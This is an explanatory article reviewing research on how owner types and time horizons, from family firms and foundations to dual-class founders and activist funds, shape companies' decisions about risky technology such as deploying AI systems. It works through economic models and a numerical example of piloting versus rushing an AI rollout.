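# Do long-horizon owners make different technology risk decisions than short-horizon owners?

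## Types of owner, time horizons and technology risk

An owner's horizon is the length of time it expects to hold its stake in a company, which determines how far ahead it gains or loses from today's decisions. A founding family may plan to hand its business to grandchildren, while a trading fund may sell its shares within three months. Researchers in finance and management have long asked whether companies whose owners have long horizons take more or less risk, spend more on research, lay off fewer people or do less harm to others. The question now applies to artificial intelligence too. Most companies that use AI are deployers, which bring the systems into their own work, rather than developers, which build them. Each deployer has to decide how quickly to rely on a technology whose failures it cannot fully foresee.

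### Kinds of company

In a family firm, a founder or the founder's relatives hold enough shares or posts to steer the company. The Walton family, for example, owned 47 percent of Walmart, according to Temple University. Researchers disagree about how much is enough. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners*, a study of Danish companies, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) counted any company in which a family held at least 5 percent. By that rule, about 40 percent of the companies without a foundation owner were family firms. Other studies set the threshold for control at 10 or 20 percent.

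A foundation-owned company is a business controlled by a foundation that has no owners and normally cannot sell control. Examples include the German engineering group Bosch, Rolex, and India's Tata. Such companies are rare. Thomsen's very rough estimate is perhaps 4,300 worldwide, excluding subsidiaries. Many of the best data come from Denmark.

A dual-class firm is a listed company with two or more kinds of share that carry different numbers of votes. SpaceX listed in June 2026 with one vote for each share sold to the public and ten for each share held by Elon Musk and a small group of insiders. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk has a claim on about 42 percent of the company's cash flows and controls more than 80 percent of its votes. Dual-class listings have become much more common in the United States since about 2010.

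An activist fund buys a minority stake in a company and presses it, publicly or privately, to change. Trian, Nelson Peltz's fund, did this at Procter & Gamble, campaigning for a board seat in 2017. A company is an activist's target only temporarily, whereas the other types of owner have a lasting relationship with the company.

Researchers usually compare these companies with a widely held, single-class company such as Microsoft, in which every share carries one vote and no shareholder is close to having control.

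The categories overlap. In a 2023 study that Adams and Ferreira review, Anderson and colleagues found that a founding family held the high-vote shares in 89 percent of the dual-class firms among some 3,000 large American companies. Comparing dual-class firms with all others therefore largely means comparing family firms with the rest.

An owner in any of these companies has cash-flow rights, the share of profits and losses it bears, and voting rights, the share of votes it commands. Villalonga and Amit (2009), in *How Are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?*, give an example in which the two differ. A family owns 80 percent of firm A. Firm A owns 40 percent of the shares in firm B but, because B has two classes of stock, 60 percent of its votes. The family's cash-flow rights in B are 0.80 × 0.40, or 32 percent. Some researchers multiply the votes in the same way and get 48 percent. Others use the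 weakest link in the chain, the smaller of 80 and 60, because they reason that a family in control of A decides how A casts all its votes. By that method, the family has 60 percent of the votes in B, so it can order a risky project there while bearing 32 cents of each dollar the project loses.

Gaps between shares and votes as wide as Musk's are unusual among established companies. Villalonga and Amit studied 515 large American corporations between 1994 and 2000. Founding families were present in about 40 percent of them, and in those companies the families held on average 15.3 percent of the shares and 18.8 percent of the votes.

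### Four things inside "long-term owner"

People call an owner "long-term" for at least four different reasons. The owner may expect to hold its stake for many years, have control of the company that nobody can take away without its consent, have most of its wealth in the firm, or care about something besides profit. The table gives the usual case for each kind of owner, but individual owners differ from it.

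| Owner | Expects to hold for long | Safe from removal | Most wealth in one firm | Aims beyond profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding family | Usually | Only with enough votes | Often | Often |
| Foundation | Yes, normally by charter | Yes | Usually, but it is nobody's personal fortune | Yes, by charter |
| Founder with high-vote shares | Often | Yes, while the share structure lasts | Often | Varies |
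| Activist fund | Usually not | Has no control to protect | No | Rarely |
| Shareholders of a widely held firm | Mixed | No | No | Rarely |

Foundations come closest to having all four. Thomsen and colleagues explain that the founder's transfer of shares to the foundation is irrevocable, that no heir can later sell them, and that the foundation has no owners of its own demanding dividends. Families, by contrast, can sell, and descendants sometimes fall out or lose interest. But an aim beyond profit need not be a public one. These foundations' most important goal is to preserve the company, and a family may mainly want a job for a son.

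Musk's position at Tesla shows how the first two columns can differ. Tesla has a single class of shares. In 2025 Musk, demanding more control, told investors he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" and then being ousted on the recommendation of firms that advise shareholders how to vote. An owner in that position may intend to stay for decades and still fear losing control next year. Conversely, a founder with high-vote shares can sell much of the stake and keep control.

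Owners differ just as much in how they spread their wealth. Faccio, Marchica and Mura, in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, traced the holdings of the largest shareholders of tens of thousands of European companies, nearly all of them private. The median shareholder held shares in one company. The average shareholder held shares in four, with wealth as concentrated as if 91 percent of it were in one of them. A few held stakes in hundreds. A large stake in a firm is therefore a poor guide to whether the firm's failure would ruin its owner.

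### Four decisions about technology

"Technology risk" also covers several different risks. A company that spends money on uncertain research risks losing that money. Adopting an unproven technology early also puts daily operations at risk. Cutting staff in the expectation that the technology will work is a bet that is hard to undo, because the people who knew the old way have left. A company may also expose customers, workers or the public to harm, and then much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision.

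A firm can be bold about one kind of technology risk and cautious about another. A drug maker may spend heavily on compounds that mostly fail, yet wait years before using an automated system with patients. A warehouse operator with no research budget may replace half its pickers with machines after a short trial. A claim such as "family firms take less risk" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the kind of risk.

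A deployer that buys its AI systems mostly has no research spending to decide on, and its other decisions amount to four choices that together make up its pace of adoption: when to start, how fast to scale, how soon to cut staff, and how much testing and oversight to put in place first. One insurer might begin this year with a few hundred claims, keep its staff, and have an adjuster check every decision the system makes. Another might wait two years, then move all its claims over in a month and dismiss the adjusters. The first adopts earlier but the second takes much more risk, so surveys that record only whether a company uses AI would rank their risk in the wrong order.

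### Measuring horizon and risk-taking

Researchers cannot observe how long an owner expects to stay, so they use stand-ins. The simplest is the type of owner, such as a family or a foundation, which they assume indicates the owner's horizon. Thomsen and colleagues also measure how much the largest owner's stake changes over the years, because they take a steady stake as a sign of commitment.

The usual measure of an investment fund's time horizon is how often it trades. Bushee (2004), in *Identifying and Attracting the "Right" Investors*, uses statistical grouping to sort American institutions into three types, based on how stable their holdings are and how large a stake they take in each company. "Transient" funds trade a great deal and hold small stakes, "dedicated" funds hold large stakes for long periods, and "quasi-indexers" hold small stakes in many companies and seldom sell. "Short-term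 institutional investors" usually means transient funds, and the other two types count as long-term. Between 1983 and 2002, 31 percent of institutions were transient, 8 percent were dedicated and 61 percent were quasi-indexers.

In Bushee's examples from 2001, Numeric Investors, a transient fund, sold 73.7 percent of its portfolio by value each quarter. CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund and a quasi-indexer, sold 8 percent, and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, a dedicated investor, sold 0.6 percent. CalPERS and Berkshire are both patient, but Bushee classifies them separately because Berkshire owned on average 10.9 percent of each company it invested in and CalPERS 0.8 percent.

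Legal form is a weak substitute for classifying owners by how they trade. Bushee classed 30 percent of pension funds and endowments as transient, compared with 11 percent of banks, although pension funds might seem the natural long-term investors. Bushee (2025) sets out the faults of the trading measure in *Institutional Investor Classification Data*. Managers who run many mutual funds often shift from one class to another between years. New managers have no class for their first two years, and so many have entered the market recently that a large number now have none. The measure also records only past trading, so researchers have to assume a fund will keep trading the same way.

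Risk-taking has three common measures. The first is how much a company's profit varies over time. Faccio and colleagues divide operating profit by total assets, subtract the average for the same industry and country in that year, and take the standard deviation over five years. Subtracting the average removes booms and slumps shared by the whole industry in that country. The result reflects all of a company's risks, technological or not. Poor management can also make profits volatile, so Faccio and colleagues hold the level of profitability constant.

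The second measure is debt. A company that borrows heavily is more likely to fail when business is bad, so researchers treat a high share of owners' capital as a sign of caution. This caution is financial, and it may even allow more technical risk, since a company with little debt can survive a failed project.

The third measure, research intensity, is research and development spending divided by sales or assets. It comes closest to technology but covers only the first of the four decisions. A bank that rents an AI system by the month may record none of the cost as research. Some researchers combine several measures into an index of long-termism. Thomsen and colleagues use one that combines research spending with items such as capital spending, sales growth and debt maturity. Such an index can hide that a company is bold on one item and timid on another. None of these measures captures how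 early a company adopts a technology it buys, or how much it tests first. Researchers need surveys and company case studies for that.

### Separating the owner's effect from the company's

If companies with long-term owners spend more on research, the owners may have caused it, or patient owners may have picked companies that already spent heavily on research. Researchers call the second possibility selection, a term that also covers firms choosing their owners.

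Bushee found that, among American companies that could reverse an expected fall in earnings by cutting research between 1983 and 1994, those with mostly transient shareholders were significantly more likely to do so. Bushee interprets this as a result of pressure on managers. But the same article describes transient funds seeking out companies that issue frequent forecasts and news, and reports work by Bin Ke and Kathy Petroni in which these funds began selling up to one quarter before a run of rising earnings ended. Funds that choose companies this way and anticipate trouble may end up holding companies whose managers would have cut research anyway.

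The simplest remedy is to compare similar companies. The foundation-owned companies in Thomsen and colleagues' data had 817 employees on average, against 38 for companies in general, so a raw comparison would largely measure size. Matching pairs each company with a similar one under different ownership. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in a study that Adams and Ferreira discuss, paired 563 newly listed dual-class firms with single-class firms of similar industry, assets and earlier profitability. Dual-class firms had lower valuations on average across the full sample, but in the matched pairs they had higher valuations at the end of the listing year, when their market value relative to assets averaged 3.20, against 2.81 for their partners. Matching can only account for characteristics that researchers can observe. Investors' enthusiasm for a company could win its founder both a high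 price and extra votes, and accounting data would not show that enthusiasm.

Faccio and colleagues followed 84 European companies before and after they passed to an heir, and compared them with matched companies that had no succession. They were testing the theory that owners with more of their wealth in one firm run it more cautiously, and the heirs had slightly fewer other holdings than the people they replaced. Profit swings fell from 4.09 to 3.50 percentage points in the inherited companies and rose from 4.02 to 4.37 in the matched ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −0.94 points. A gap that large would appear about 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect.

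The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is suspiciously large. Heirs held stakes in only slightly fewer companies than their predecessors, 3.8 on average against 4.1, yet profit swings shrank by about a seventh. In the same paper's comparison across all companies, the far larger difference in holdings between the bottom and top quarters of owners went with a difference of only about 8 percent in profit swings. Some of the heirs' added caution probably comes from differences in age, experience and temperament between them and their parents.

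In a natural experiment, an outside event changes ownership or competition for reasons unrelated to the firm's own plans. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) applied the same logic to management in Denmark, using the sex of a departing chief executive's firstborn child. The child's sex is a matter of chance, and companies with firstborn boys and firstborn girls did not differ beforehand in size, age or profitability. But 39 percent of companies passed the top job to a relative when the firstborn was a boy, compared with 29.4 percent when the firstborn was a girl. If profits then fall further in the first group, the extra family successions are the likely reason, and dividing the gap in profits by the 9.6-point gap in successions gives the effect of one family succession. The estimated effect is a fall of at least four percentage points in operating profit relative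 to assets, much larger than a plain comparison of family and other successions shows.

The estimate applies only to companies where the child's sex changed the decision. It also concerns who manages a company, not who owns it or for how long.

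## Why an owner's horizon might change decisions about risky technology

In the simplest economic theory, an owner's horizon makes no difference. Suppose a company spends money this year on modernising a factory and the gains arrive five years later. If investors understand the plan, the share price rises at once, and a fund that sells next month still gets its share of the gain. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* starts from this benchmark and examines how real markets depart from it. One departure is that share prices also move on trades unrelated to a company's prospects, and this extra volatility could make capital more expensive.

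An owner's horizon matters only if what the owner collects on leaving doesn't fully reflect the company's long-run gains. Outsiders may be unable to see an investment. The person in control may lose the company before the investment pays off. An owner may have too much wealth in the company to accept a gamble that others would take, or may want something from the company that no buyer would pay for. Researchers have developed theories about each of these possibilities.

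### Cutting investments that outsiders cannot see

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice a company's future for the sake of its share price even when investors are rational and expect this.

In Stein's model, a company's profit has a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a one-off part. Investors see only the total, so they treat a high profit this year as partial evidence of high profits later. Managers can raise this year's total by cutting investment that outsiders cannot see. Stein treats such a cut as borrowing from next year's profit at a high interest rate. Managers first cut projects that barely earn the return shareholders require, and each further cut costs the company more.

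Managers who cared only about the long run would not cut good projects to inflate current profit. Stein assumes that managers sell a fraction of their shares at the current price each year. That fraction can also stand for other reasons to care about today's price: a takeover may force them to sell, the company may need to issue new shares, or they may be acting for shareholders who need cash. Investors expect managers to inflate profit, so they subtract the usual amount from the profit they see. If a manager stopped inflating, reported profit would fall, investors would still subtract the usual amount, and they would conclude that the company had weakened. Managers therefore keep cutting good projects, even though investors' forecasts are right. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

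In equilibrium, managers cut until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here b is the profit managers bring forward, and c′(b) is how much of next year's profit they give up to bring forward the last dollar. The return that shareholders require is r, the fraction of shares that managers sell is π, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight investors put on the latest profit when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r, and managers cancel no project that would return more than r. If r is 10 percent, π is one tenth and α is 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.47, so managers cancel hidden projects that would have returned up to 47 percent. If they sell a fifth of their shares, the threshold passes 90 percent. These values are invented, but they show how steeply the damage grows as managers put more weight on today's share price.

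An owner's horizon affects the decision through π. If a family never sells and has enough votes to block any takeover, π is close to zero. It may rise if the family has to sell shares to pay an inheritance tax.

Stein's model also implies that managers would first cut investment that outsiders can't easily see. They gain less by cutting a new factory, which is visible, or research and development, which companies report as a separate item. Stein's examples of hidden investment are extra staff to look after clients and low prices that win customers for later. When a company introduces an AI system, trial runs, staff training and human checks on the system's decisions look much like any other running cost in the accounts. By Stein's reasoning, owners who watch the share price would cut these before research. Early layoffs also fit the model, since they raise current profit while the loss of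 experienced people shows up later.

The economist Michael Jensen argued, by contrast, that pressure from the stock market disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money. On that view, executives who complain about the pressure are defending their own freedom. Stein accepts that some managers waste money, but argues that investors who cannot see everything will force out good projects along with bad ones. Jensen also pointed to evidence that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein thinks this proves little, because managers who set the hurdle for investment too high announce only excellent projects, so investors should welcome the announcements even if companies are investing too little.

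Stein's theory can also accommodate young companies with large losses and high share prices, another apparent counterexample. When a company has not yet developed its main product, current profit is a poor guide to its future, so α is near zero and managers gain little by inflating profit. A money manager told Stein that analysts of such firms joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Stein's replies are good, but they leave the theory hard to refute. Stein concedes that accounting data cannot rule out many kinds of short-sighted behaviour, because managers cut investments that do not appear in the accounts.

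### Votes that protect good and bad founders alike

A founder may also avoid slow projects for fear of losing the company before the projects succeed. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), in *Dual class IPOs*, modelled this choice for an entrepreneur who takes a company public to fund a project.

The founder can choose a slow project or a quick one. Investors see the choice but do not know whether the founder is talented. The slow project is worth more under a talented founder, but it shows fewer early signs of success. Under an untalented founder, it is worth no more than the quick one. After the listing, investors receive a rough signal of progress, and a rival may then try to take control. If every share carries one vote, disappointed investors may back the rival, even a less able one. A talented founder who fears this may settle for the quick project.

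Shares with extra votes remove the danger of losing control to a rival, so a talented founder can take on a slow project. But they also let an untalented founder stop making an effort. Investors cannot tell the two apart at the listing, so the price they pay allows for both. Founders also enjoy being in control, which gives them a reason to want extra votes even if no one else benefits.

In the 2006 working-paper version, *Dual Class IPOs, Share Recapitalizations, and Unifications*, founders choose extra votes and the slow project if they have a strong reputation and work in an industry where slow projects are worth much more than quick ones. Founders with a weak reputation choose equal votes and the quick project if there is little difference between the projects. Companies should therefore drop the extra votes when results disappoint, when a founder hands over to professional managers,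 or when the industry matures. Founders can also take a smaller voting advantage, enough to defeat a weak rival but not a strong one, which keeps even untalented founders working.

The model deals with how patient owners are, but not with how careful they are. A protected founder can run a three-year trial of an automated system, but can also keep a failing system running for three years while shareholders object. Adams and Ferreira observe that any arrangement that protects visionaries who are right will also protect those who are wrong.

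Some newer models cast doubt on how much protection extra votes give. In one by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), a more capable bidder wants to buy control from an incumbent who knows more about the company's value. When votes and cash-flow rights come together, the bidder has to buy a large block of shares, and the incumbent can use that private knowledge to hold out for a high price. When a few shares carry most of the votes, the bidder pays less and the two are more likely to agree. The model does not apply to a founder who would refuse to sell at any price.

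Managers with secure jobs may avoid difficult decisions, neither gambling nor planning ahead. Economists call this pattern the "quiet life". Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991 to make hostile takeovers harder. After a hostile buyer acquired a large stake, these laws blocked mergers and asset sales between that buyer and the company for three to five years, unless the board had approved in advance.

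Each law covered companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers gained protection. In protected companies, wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and the companies stayed about the same size. Productivity fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent.

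If managers treat new technology as they treated factories, protecting them from takeovers would lead to late adoption and few layoffs. However, these were mostly hired managers with little of their own money in the company. At large American companies, 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the shares. A founding family with a third of the shares would lose much more of its own money by avoiding difficult decisions. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* examines laws that make takeovers harder and finds that operating performance dropped significantly only where competition was weak.

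In Banerjee and Masulis's (2017) model, a controlling owner may also turn down a profitable project to keep control, because issuing voting shares to pay for it would shrink the owner's share of the votes. Non-voting shares let the company raise the money without this dilution. Unequal voting rights therefore lead to more investment in the model, even if the owner is not especially patient or talented.

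### Wealth and family pride in a single company

Gaining or losing a dollar matters differently to an owner with a small stake in each of fifty companies than to one with everything in a single company. The theories so far do not account for this difference.

Suppose a project is equally likely to double the money invested in it or to lose 60 percent. On average it gains 20 percent. An investor who puts 2 percent of their wealth into it ends up 2 percent richer or 1.2 percent poorer, and can make many such bets. An owner who stakes everything on such a project twice, winning once and losing once, is left with 80 percent of their original wealth, and so has good reason to refuse. Faccio and colleagues tested this theory on European heirs.

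Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, describe how economists had concluded that families avoid risky but promising investments because they hold so much of their wealth in one firm, and that economies that depend on family firms grow more slowly as a result. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues think this leaves out much of what families want. They call the non-financial benefits a family gets from its company, such as identity, influence and the continuation of the dynasty, "socioemotional wealth". A family that loses control loses these benefits, even if it receives a fair price for its shares.

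They then separate two kinds of risk. "Performance hazard" is the chance that the company fails or falls short of its target. "Venturing risk" comes from trying new products, technologies or ways of working, which makes results more variable and may also improve them. In their theory, a family accepts more performance hazard if keeping control requires it. This brings the company closer to failure, so the family becomes more careful about new ventures.

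The study covered family-owned olive oil mills in southern Spain, which could join a cooperative or stay independent. Joining made the business safer but ended the family's control. A new technology can pose a similar choice. A family might reject a shared platform that would make its business more reliable because an outside firm would then run the part of the work that the family's reputation depends on.

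A family whose name is on the product suffers personally when it fails, so concern for reputation may protect customers and workers. But strong family ties can also harm them, according to Kellermanns, Eddleston and Zellweger in *Extending the Socioemotional Wealth Perspective*. These ties can produce an "us-against-them" attitude in which the family puts its own needs first, and can lead relatives to ignore controls or excuse fraud because they regard family and firm as one. Heirs who feel trapped in the business may also care little about the people it affects. The same attachment could therefore lead a family to test a dangerous system thoroughly or to hide that it failed.

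### How family influence affects the adoption of disruptive technology

König, Kammerlander and Enders (2013), in *The Family Innovator's Dilemma*, apply these ideas to discontinuous technologies, which depart sharply from an industry's usual path and make much of its existing knowledge obsolete, as digital imaging did. An AI system that drafts an insurer's letters would hardly qualify, but one that settles claims without adjusters might.

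König and colleagues treat family influence as stronger the more the family's goals and relationships overlap with those of the business. They argue that this influence weakens three familiar obstacles to change but strengthens two others. Family firms have fewer formal procedures, depend less on outside investors, and see less infighting, because nobody can easily challenge the family's authority. But families are more attached to their staff, suppliers and existing assets, and their managers' thinking becomes rigid because they tend to serve for a long time, resemble one another and take little outside advice.

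The obstacles affect different stages of adoption, so the predictions differ by stage.

| Stage or aspect of adoption | Prediction as family influence grows | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the technology as important | Later | Managers look for news within their own trade |
| Deciding to adopt it | No prediction | Less pressure from investors, but stronger ties to the old business |
| Carrying out the decision | Faster | Fewer procedures and less internal opposition |
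| Money committed each year | Less | The family avoids outside funding, so the company's own cash sets the limit |
| Number of years of commitment | More | No outside investors demand quick returns |
| Changing working routines | Less flexible | Rigid thinking and attachment to existing assets |

The reasoning about recognition is the least obvious. Staff with fewer formal rules should be freer to look for new things, but they tend to look in areas they already know. König and colleagues give the example of Langenscheidt, a family-influenced German publisher of dictionaries. They suggest that in the early 2000s its employees would have had few rules about where to look for innovations and would have looked for better layouts and new authors. Staff at a listed rival such as Wolters Kluwer worked under stricter rules but knew more about digital business.

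Family owners face the "family innovator's dilemma" when they decide whether to adopt a technology. Refusing it endangers the company they want to pass on, but adopting it disrupts relationships they value now. Siku, a German maker of toy cars, did not decide to sell new models online until 2012, although customers had asked for it. The company said online sales would hurt the shops that had long sold its products. Non-family companies also delay, because their managers first want to show investors a predictable return. Since both kinds of company have reasons to wait, König and colleagues do not predict which will decide sooner.

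Total spending depends on how much a firm spends each year and for how many years. A family firm that spends 5 a year for ten years and a listed firm that spends 10 a year for five both spend 50 in total, but a comparison in year three would make the family firm look timid, and one in year seven would show that only the family firm was still investing. König and colleagues cite the Otto Group, a German family company, as an example of persistence. It invested cautiously and continuously in internet retailing, survived several failures, and had become the world's second-largest online retailer by the time of their paper.

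The theory mainly concerns when a company starts and how fast it scales. On jobs, it predicts that families will try to move existing employees into the new business, even some who lack the skills for it. It has no proposition about testing, and its logic could imply either more testing or less. A family under no pressure from investors has time for trials, but a company with few formal procedures may also have few formal checks. The theory describes firms that launch products based on a new technology. A deployer that rents an AI system needs much less capital, so the limit on annual spending may hardly affect it.

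*Note on Family Influence and the Adoption of Discontinuous Technologies* objects that the theory oversimplifies family influence by treating families as one type, when family firms differ a good deal. *The family innovator's dilemma revisited* (Szewczyk, Kurzhals and colleagues, 2022) tested parts of the theory on American retailers' move into e-commerce, and the results depended on how family influence was measured.

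### A worked example: rush or pilot?

A numerical example can show the effect of horizon alone. Suppose a company can put an AI system into full use now and earn 20 a year for ten years. There is a one-in-ten chance that the system has a hidden defect, in which case it earns 20 in the first year, causes damage that costs the company 500, and has to be withdrawn. The company can instead run a one-year pilot, which earns only 2 but reveals any defect before full use. The example ignores discounting, so a gain in year ten counts as much as a gain today.

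For an owner who keeps the company for ten years, full use now is worth 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × (20 − 500) = 132 on average. The pilot is worth 2 + 0.9 × 180 = 164 on average, because a sound system still has nine years to run and the company drops a defective one. The value of waiting is the difference, 32, because the company gives up 18 in the first year and avoids an expected loss of 50.

Another owner sells at the end of year one. If buyers know nothing about the possible defect, they pay 180 for the nine years of earnings they expect. Full use brings this owner 20 + 180 = 200. The pilot still brings 164 on average, because buyers pay 180 if the system passes and nothing if it fails. So the short-term owner skips the pilot, and the buyer unknowingly takes on the risk.

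If buyers allow for the risk of a defect, they pay 0.9 × 180 − 0.1 × 500 = 112. Full use now is then worth 132 to the seller, the same as to the long-term owner, and both choose the pilot. The short-term owner still prefers the pilot if buyers underestimate the chance of a defect, as long as they put it above about 5 percent, roughly half the true figure.

The table adds two variations.

| Situation | One-year owner: full use now | One-year owner: pilot | Ten-year owner: full use now | Ten-year owner: pilot |
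|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers unaware of the defect risk | 200 | 164 | 132 | 164 |
| Buyers allow for the risk correctly | 132 | 164 | 132 | 164 |
| Buyers unaware; rivals cut a late starter's gains to 15 a year | 200 | 123.5 | 132 | 123.5 |
| Scaling costs 40; buyers pay nothing for future gains | −20 | 2 | 92 | 128 |

In the third row, rivals win customers while the company runs its pilot, so a sound system earns only 15 a year afterwards. The pilot is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 135 = 123.5, less than the 132 from full use, so the long-term owner rushes too. The defect is as likely and as costly as before, and only the loss from delay has changed. The long-term owner switches to full use once a late starter's gains fall to about 16 a year. An investor with shares in all the rivals would have less reason to race, because one company's gain is partly another's loss.

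The third row also shows that a long horizon and concentrated wealth can favor different choices. Full use is better than the pilot by 8.5 on average, but it carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 480, while the pilot's worst result is a gain of 2. A family with its whole fortune in the company might give up the extra 8.5 to avoid that risk, while a foundation or a widely diversified fund with the same horizon might not.

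In the last row, the company has to pay 40 before it can use the system at full scale, and share buyers ignore the system's future earnings. The one-year owner would pay 40 to collect 20, so never scales the system. The ten-year owner runs the pilot and scales the system if it proves sound, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × (180 − 40) = 128. The short horizon makes the owner too cautious here, rather than reckless as in the first row.

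The value of waiting also depends on whether the pilot reveals defects. Some appear only when thousands of customers use a system, or after staff have stopped checking it. A pilot that never catches the defect is worth 2 + 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × (20 − 500) = 116, less than starting at once. The pilot is worthwhile for the ten-year owner only if it catches the defect at least one time in three.

The example also assumes that the company pays for all the damage. If the company pays less than 180 of the 500, and customers or the public bear the rest, the ten-year owner does better by rushing even without rivals. A long horizon gives an owner no reason to avoid harm that never affects the company. It may help when the harm affects the company late, through a lawsuit or lost reputation, after a short-term owner would have sold.

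Aghion and Stein (2008) model companies that choose between pursuing growth and improving profit margins, while stock market investors shift their attention between the two. An owner about to sell gains by rolling out a new technology quickly when investors favor growth, and by postponing the expense or using the technology mainly to cut staff when they favor margins. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether long-horizon owners adopt a risky technology earlier or later than short-horizon owners, or with more or less care. That depends on what buyers of the shares can see, how much a company loses by starting late, and whether the owner can lose control in the meantime.

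## Family firms compared with other firms on risk and research

In theory, families have reasons both to take risks and to avoid them. In direct comparisons with other companies, family firms look cautious about some kinds of risk but not others.

### Accepting a higher risk of failure to keep control

Gomez-Mejia and colleagues used the annual reports that olive oil mills in the Spanish province of Jaén had to file between 1944 and 1998. They counted a mill as a family firm if the founders or their relatives owned it, which gave them 1,237 family mills with an average of nine workers.

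Joining a cooperative was a good deal financially, because the cooperative guaranteed a price for each ton of olives, gave technical help and easier credit, and paid little tax. But the mill lost the family's name, had to hand over everything it produced, and could never leave. The family got one vote among about 100 members. Spanish law obliged cooperatives to accept almost any mill that applied, so a mill that stayed independent had usually chosen to.

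Gomez-Mejia and colleagues found that family mills joined at about 1 percent of the rate of other mills, after allowing for size, age, equipment and how many neighbouring mills had joined. Mills owned and run by the founders' relatives joined about three times as often as founders' mills, and those where the relatives had hired professional managers joined about five times as often. Both groups still joined far less often than non-family mills.

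In any given year, a family mill that stayed independent was about twice as likely to fail as one that had joined a cooperative. Part of that gap reflects the tax breaks and subsidies that helped the cooperatives survive. But the mill owners lived in small farming towns where everyone knew about these advantages, and most families turned them down anyway.

Tonnage also varied less from year to year in family mills. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues divided each mill's variation by its average tonnage, and the result averaged 0.05 in family mills and 0.13 in the others. After they adjusted for other differences, the gap shrank to 0.02 for mills whose sales were on target. They interpret the steadier tonnage as a sign that families avoided new ventures, but the evidence is indirect. A mill can replace its presses without selling more olives, and a bad harvest changes tonnage without anyone taking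 a risk.

### Research spending in large American companies

Anderson, Duru and Reeb (2012), in *Investment policy in family controlled firms*, found that among listed American companies, family firms devote less capital to long-term investments than other firms and prefer physical assets to riskier research. For example, a family-controlled manufacturer would be more likely to build a second plant than to double its laboratory. If the product fails, the company can sell or reuse the plant, but it cannot recover the cost of failed experiments.

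This fits poorly with the idea that patient owners invest for the long run. Research often takes longer to pay off than a new plant, so patient owners should be more willing than others to fund it. Families' fear of losing money or control seems to have outweighed their patience.

Researchers largely agreed that more family ownership meant lower research intensity until Chrisman and Patel questioned it, according to *Family ownership and R&D intensity in small and medium-sized firms* (Sciascia, Nordqvist and colleagues, 2015). *Variations in R&D Investments of Family and Nonfamily Firms* (Chrisman and Patel, 2012) examined 964 companies from the Standard & Poor's 1500, an index of American shares, between 1998 and 2007. It also found that family firms usually spent less on research. But spending varied more among family firms, and they raised it relative to other firms when performance fell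 short of their goals.

Their explanation combines the family's fear of losing control with "myopic loss aversion", the idea that people who dislike losses take fewer risks if they check their results often. Suppose a research programme is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 1 each year. An owner who checks the results every year sees a loss half the time, while one who checks only after ten years sees an overall loss about 17 percent of the time, because good years usually outweigh bad ones. The second owner should find research much easier to accept.

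On this account, families differ in how much their goals favor the long term over the short term. One family may want to pass on a stronger company in thirty years, while another fears that an expensive laboratory will bring in outside scientists and investors next year. Poor performance threatens both families' goals, and research becomes a way to protect them. Chrisman and Patel therefore expected family firms' research spending to rise and become more uniform in bad times, and the data supported this.

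The olive mills don't fit this pattern neatly. Family mills showed less variation than others when sales fell below their own past level, and mills closer to failure generally took on fewer ventures. This may be because a large listed company that misses a profit target can still pay for a new project, while a mill with nine workers may go under if the project fails. A family may therefore respond to disappointing results with bolder research only if the company can survive a failed project.

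Family firms may differ from other firms in the kind of research they do, as well as the amount. Patel and Chrisman (2014), in *Risk abatement as a strategy for R&D investments in family firms*, argue that family firms doing better than they had hoped favour "exploitative" research, which improves what the company already does and gives more reliable results. Such a family firm could report the same research intensity as a listed rival but spend the money on improving an existing product, while the rival spends it on something that might not work.

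### More innovation for less money?

*Doing more with less* (Duran, Kammerlander and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 108 earlier studies from 42 countries. This kind of meta-analysis converts each study's result into a common measure, such as a correlation, and averages them, normally giving larger samples more weight. Researchers can then check whether the average varies by country or by who runs the companies.

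Duran and colleagues pooled many studies and found that family firms spent less on innovation than other firms but produced more innovation output in total, because they got more output for each dollar. With that many studies, even a small average difference can be statistically reliable, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the gap than of its practical importance.

Researchers writing for ISB, an Indian business school, report the same pattern, measuring output by the number of patents, the number of new products, or the revenue from new products. They attribute the efficiency to thrift, since families with most of their wealth in one company try hard to avoid waste and have enough votes to make managers do the same.

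Studies of patent importance, however, have less favorable results for family firms. Inventors and examiners cite the earlier patents that a new one builds on, so researchers use the number of citations a patent receives as a sign of its importance. Anderson and colleagues found fewer citations per dollar of research in family-controlled companies. Block and colleagues (2013) found that companies managed by family members received fewer patent citations than other firms, even after allowing for research spending.

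Both sets of results can be true, because a company that spends its budget on small, dependable improvements may produce many patents and products that few later inventors build on. That would fit Patel and Chrisman's argument about safer research, and it would mean family firms are efficient at a cautious kind of innovation. But the pooled studies cover 42 countries, while Anderson and colleagues studied only American companies, so the disagreement could also come from differences between the samples.

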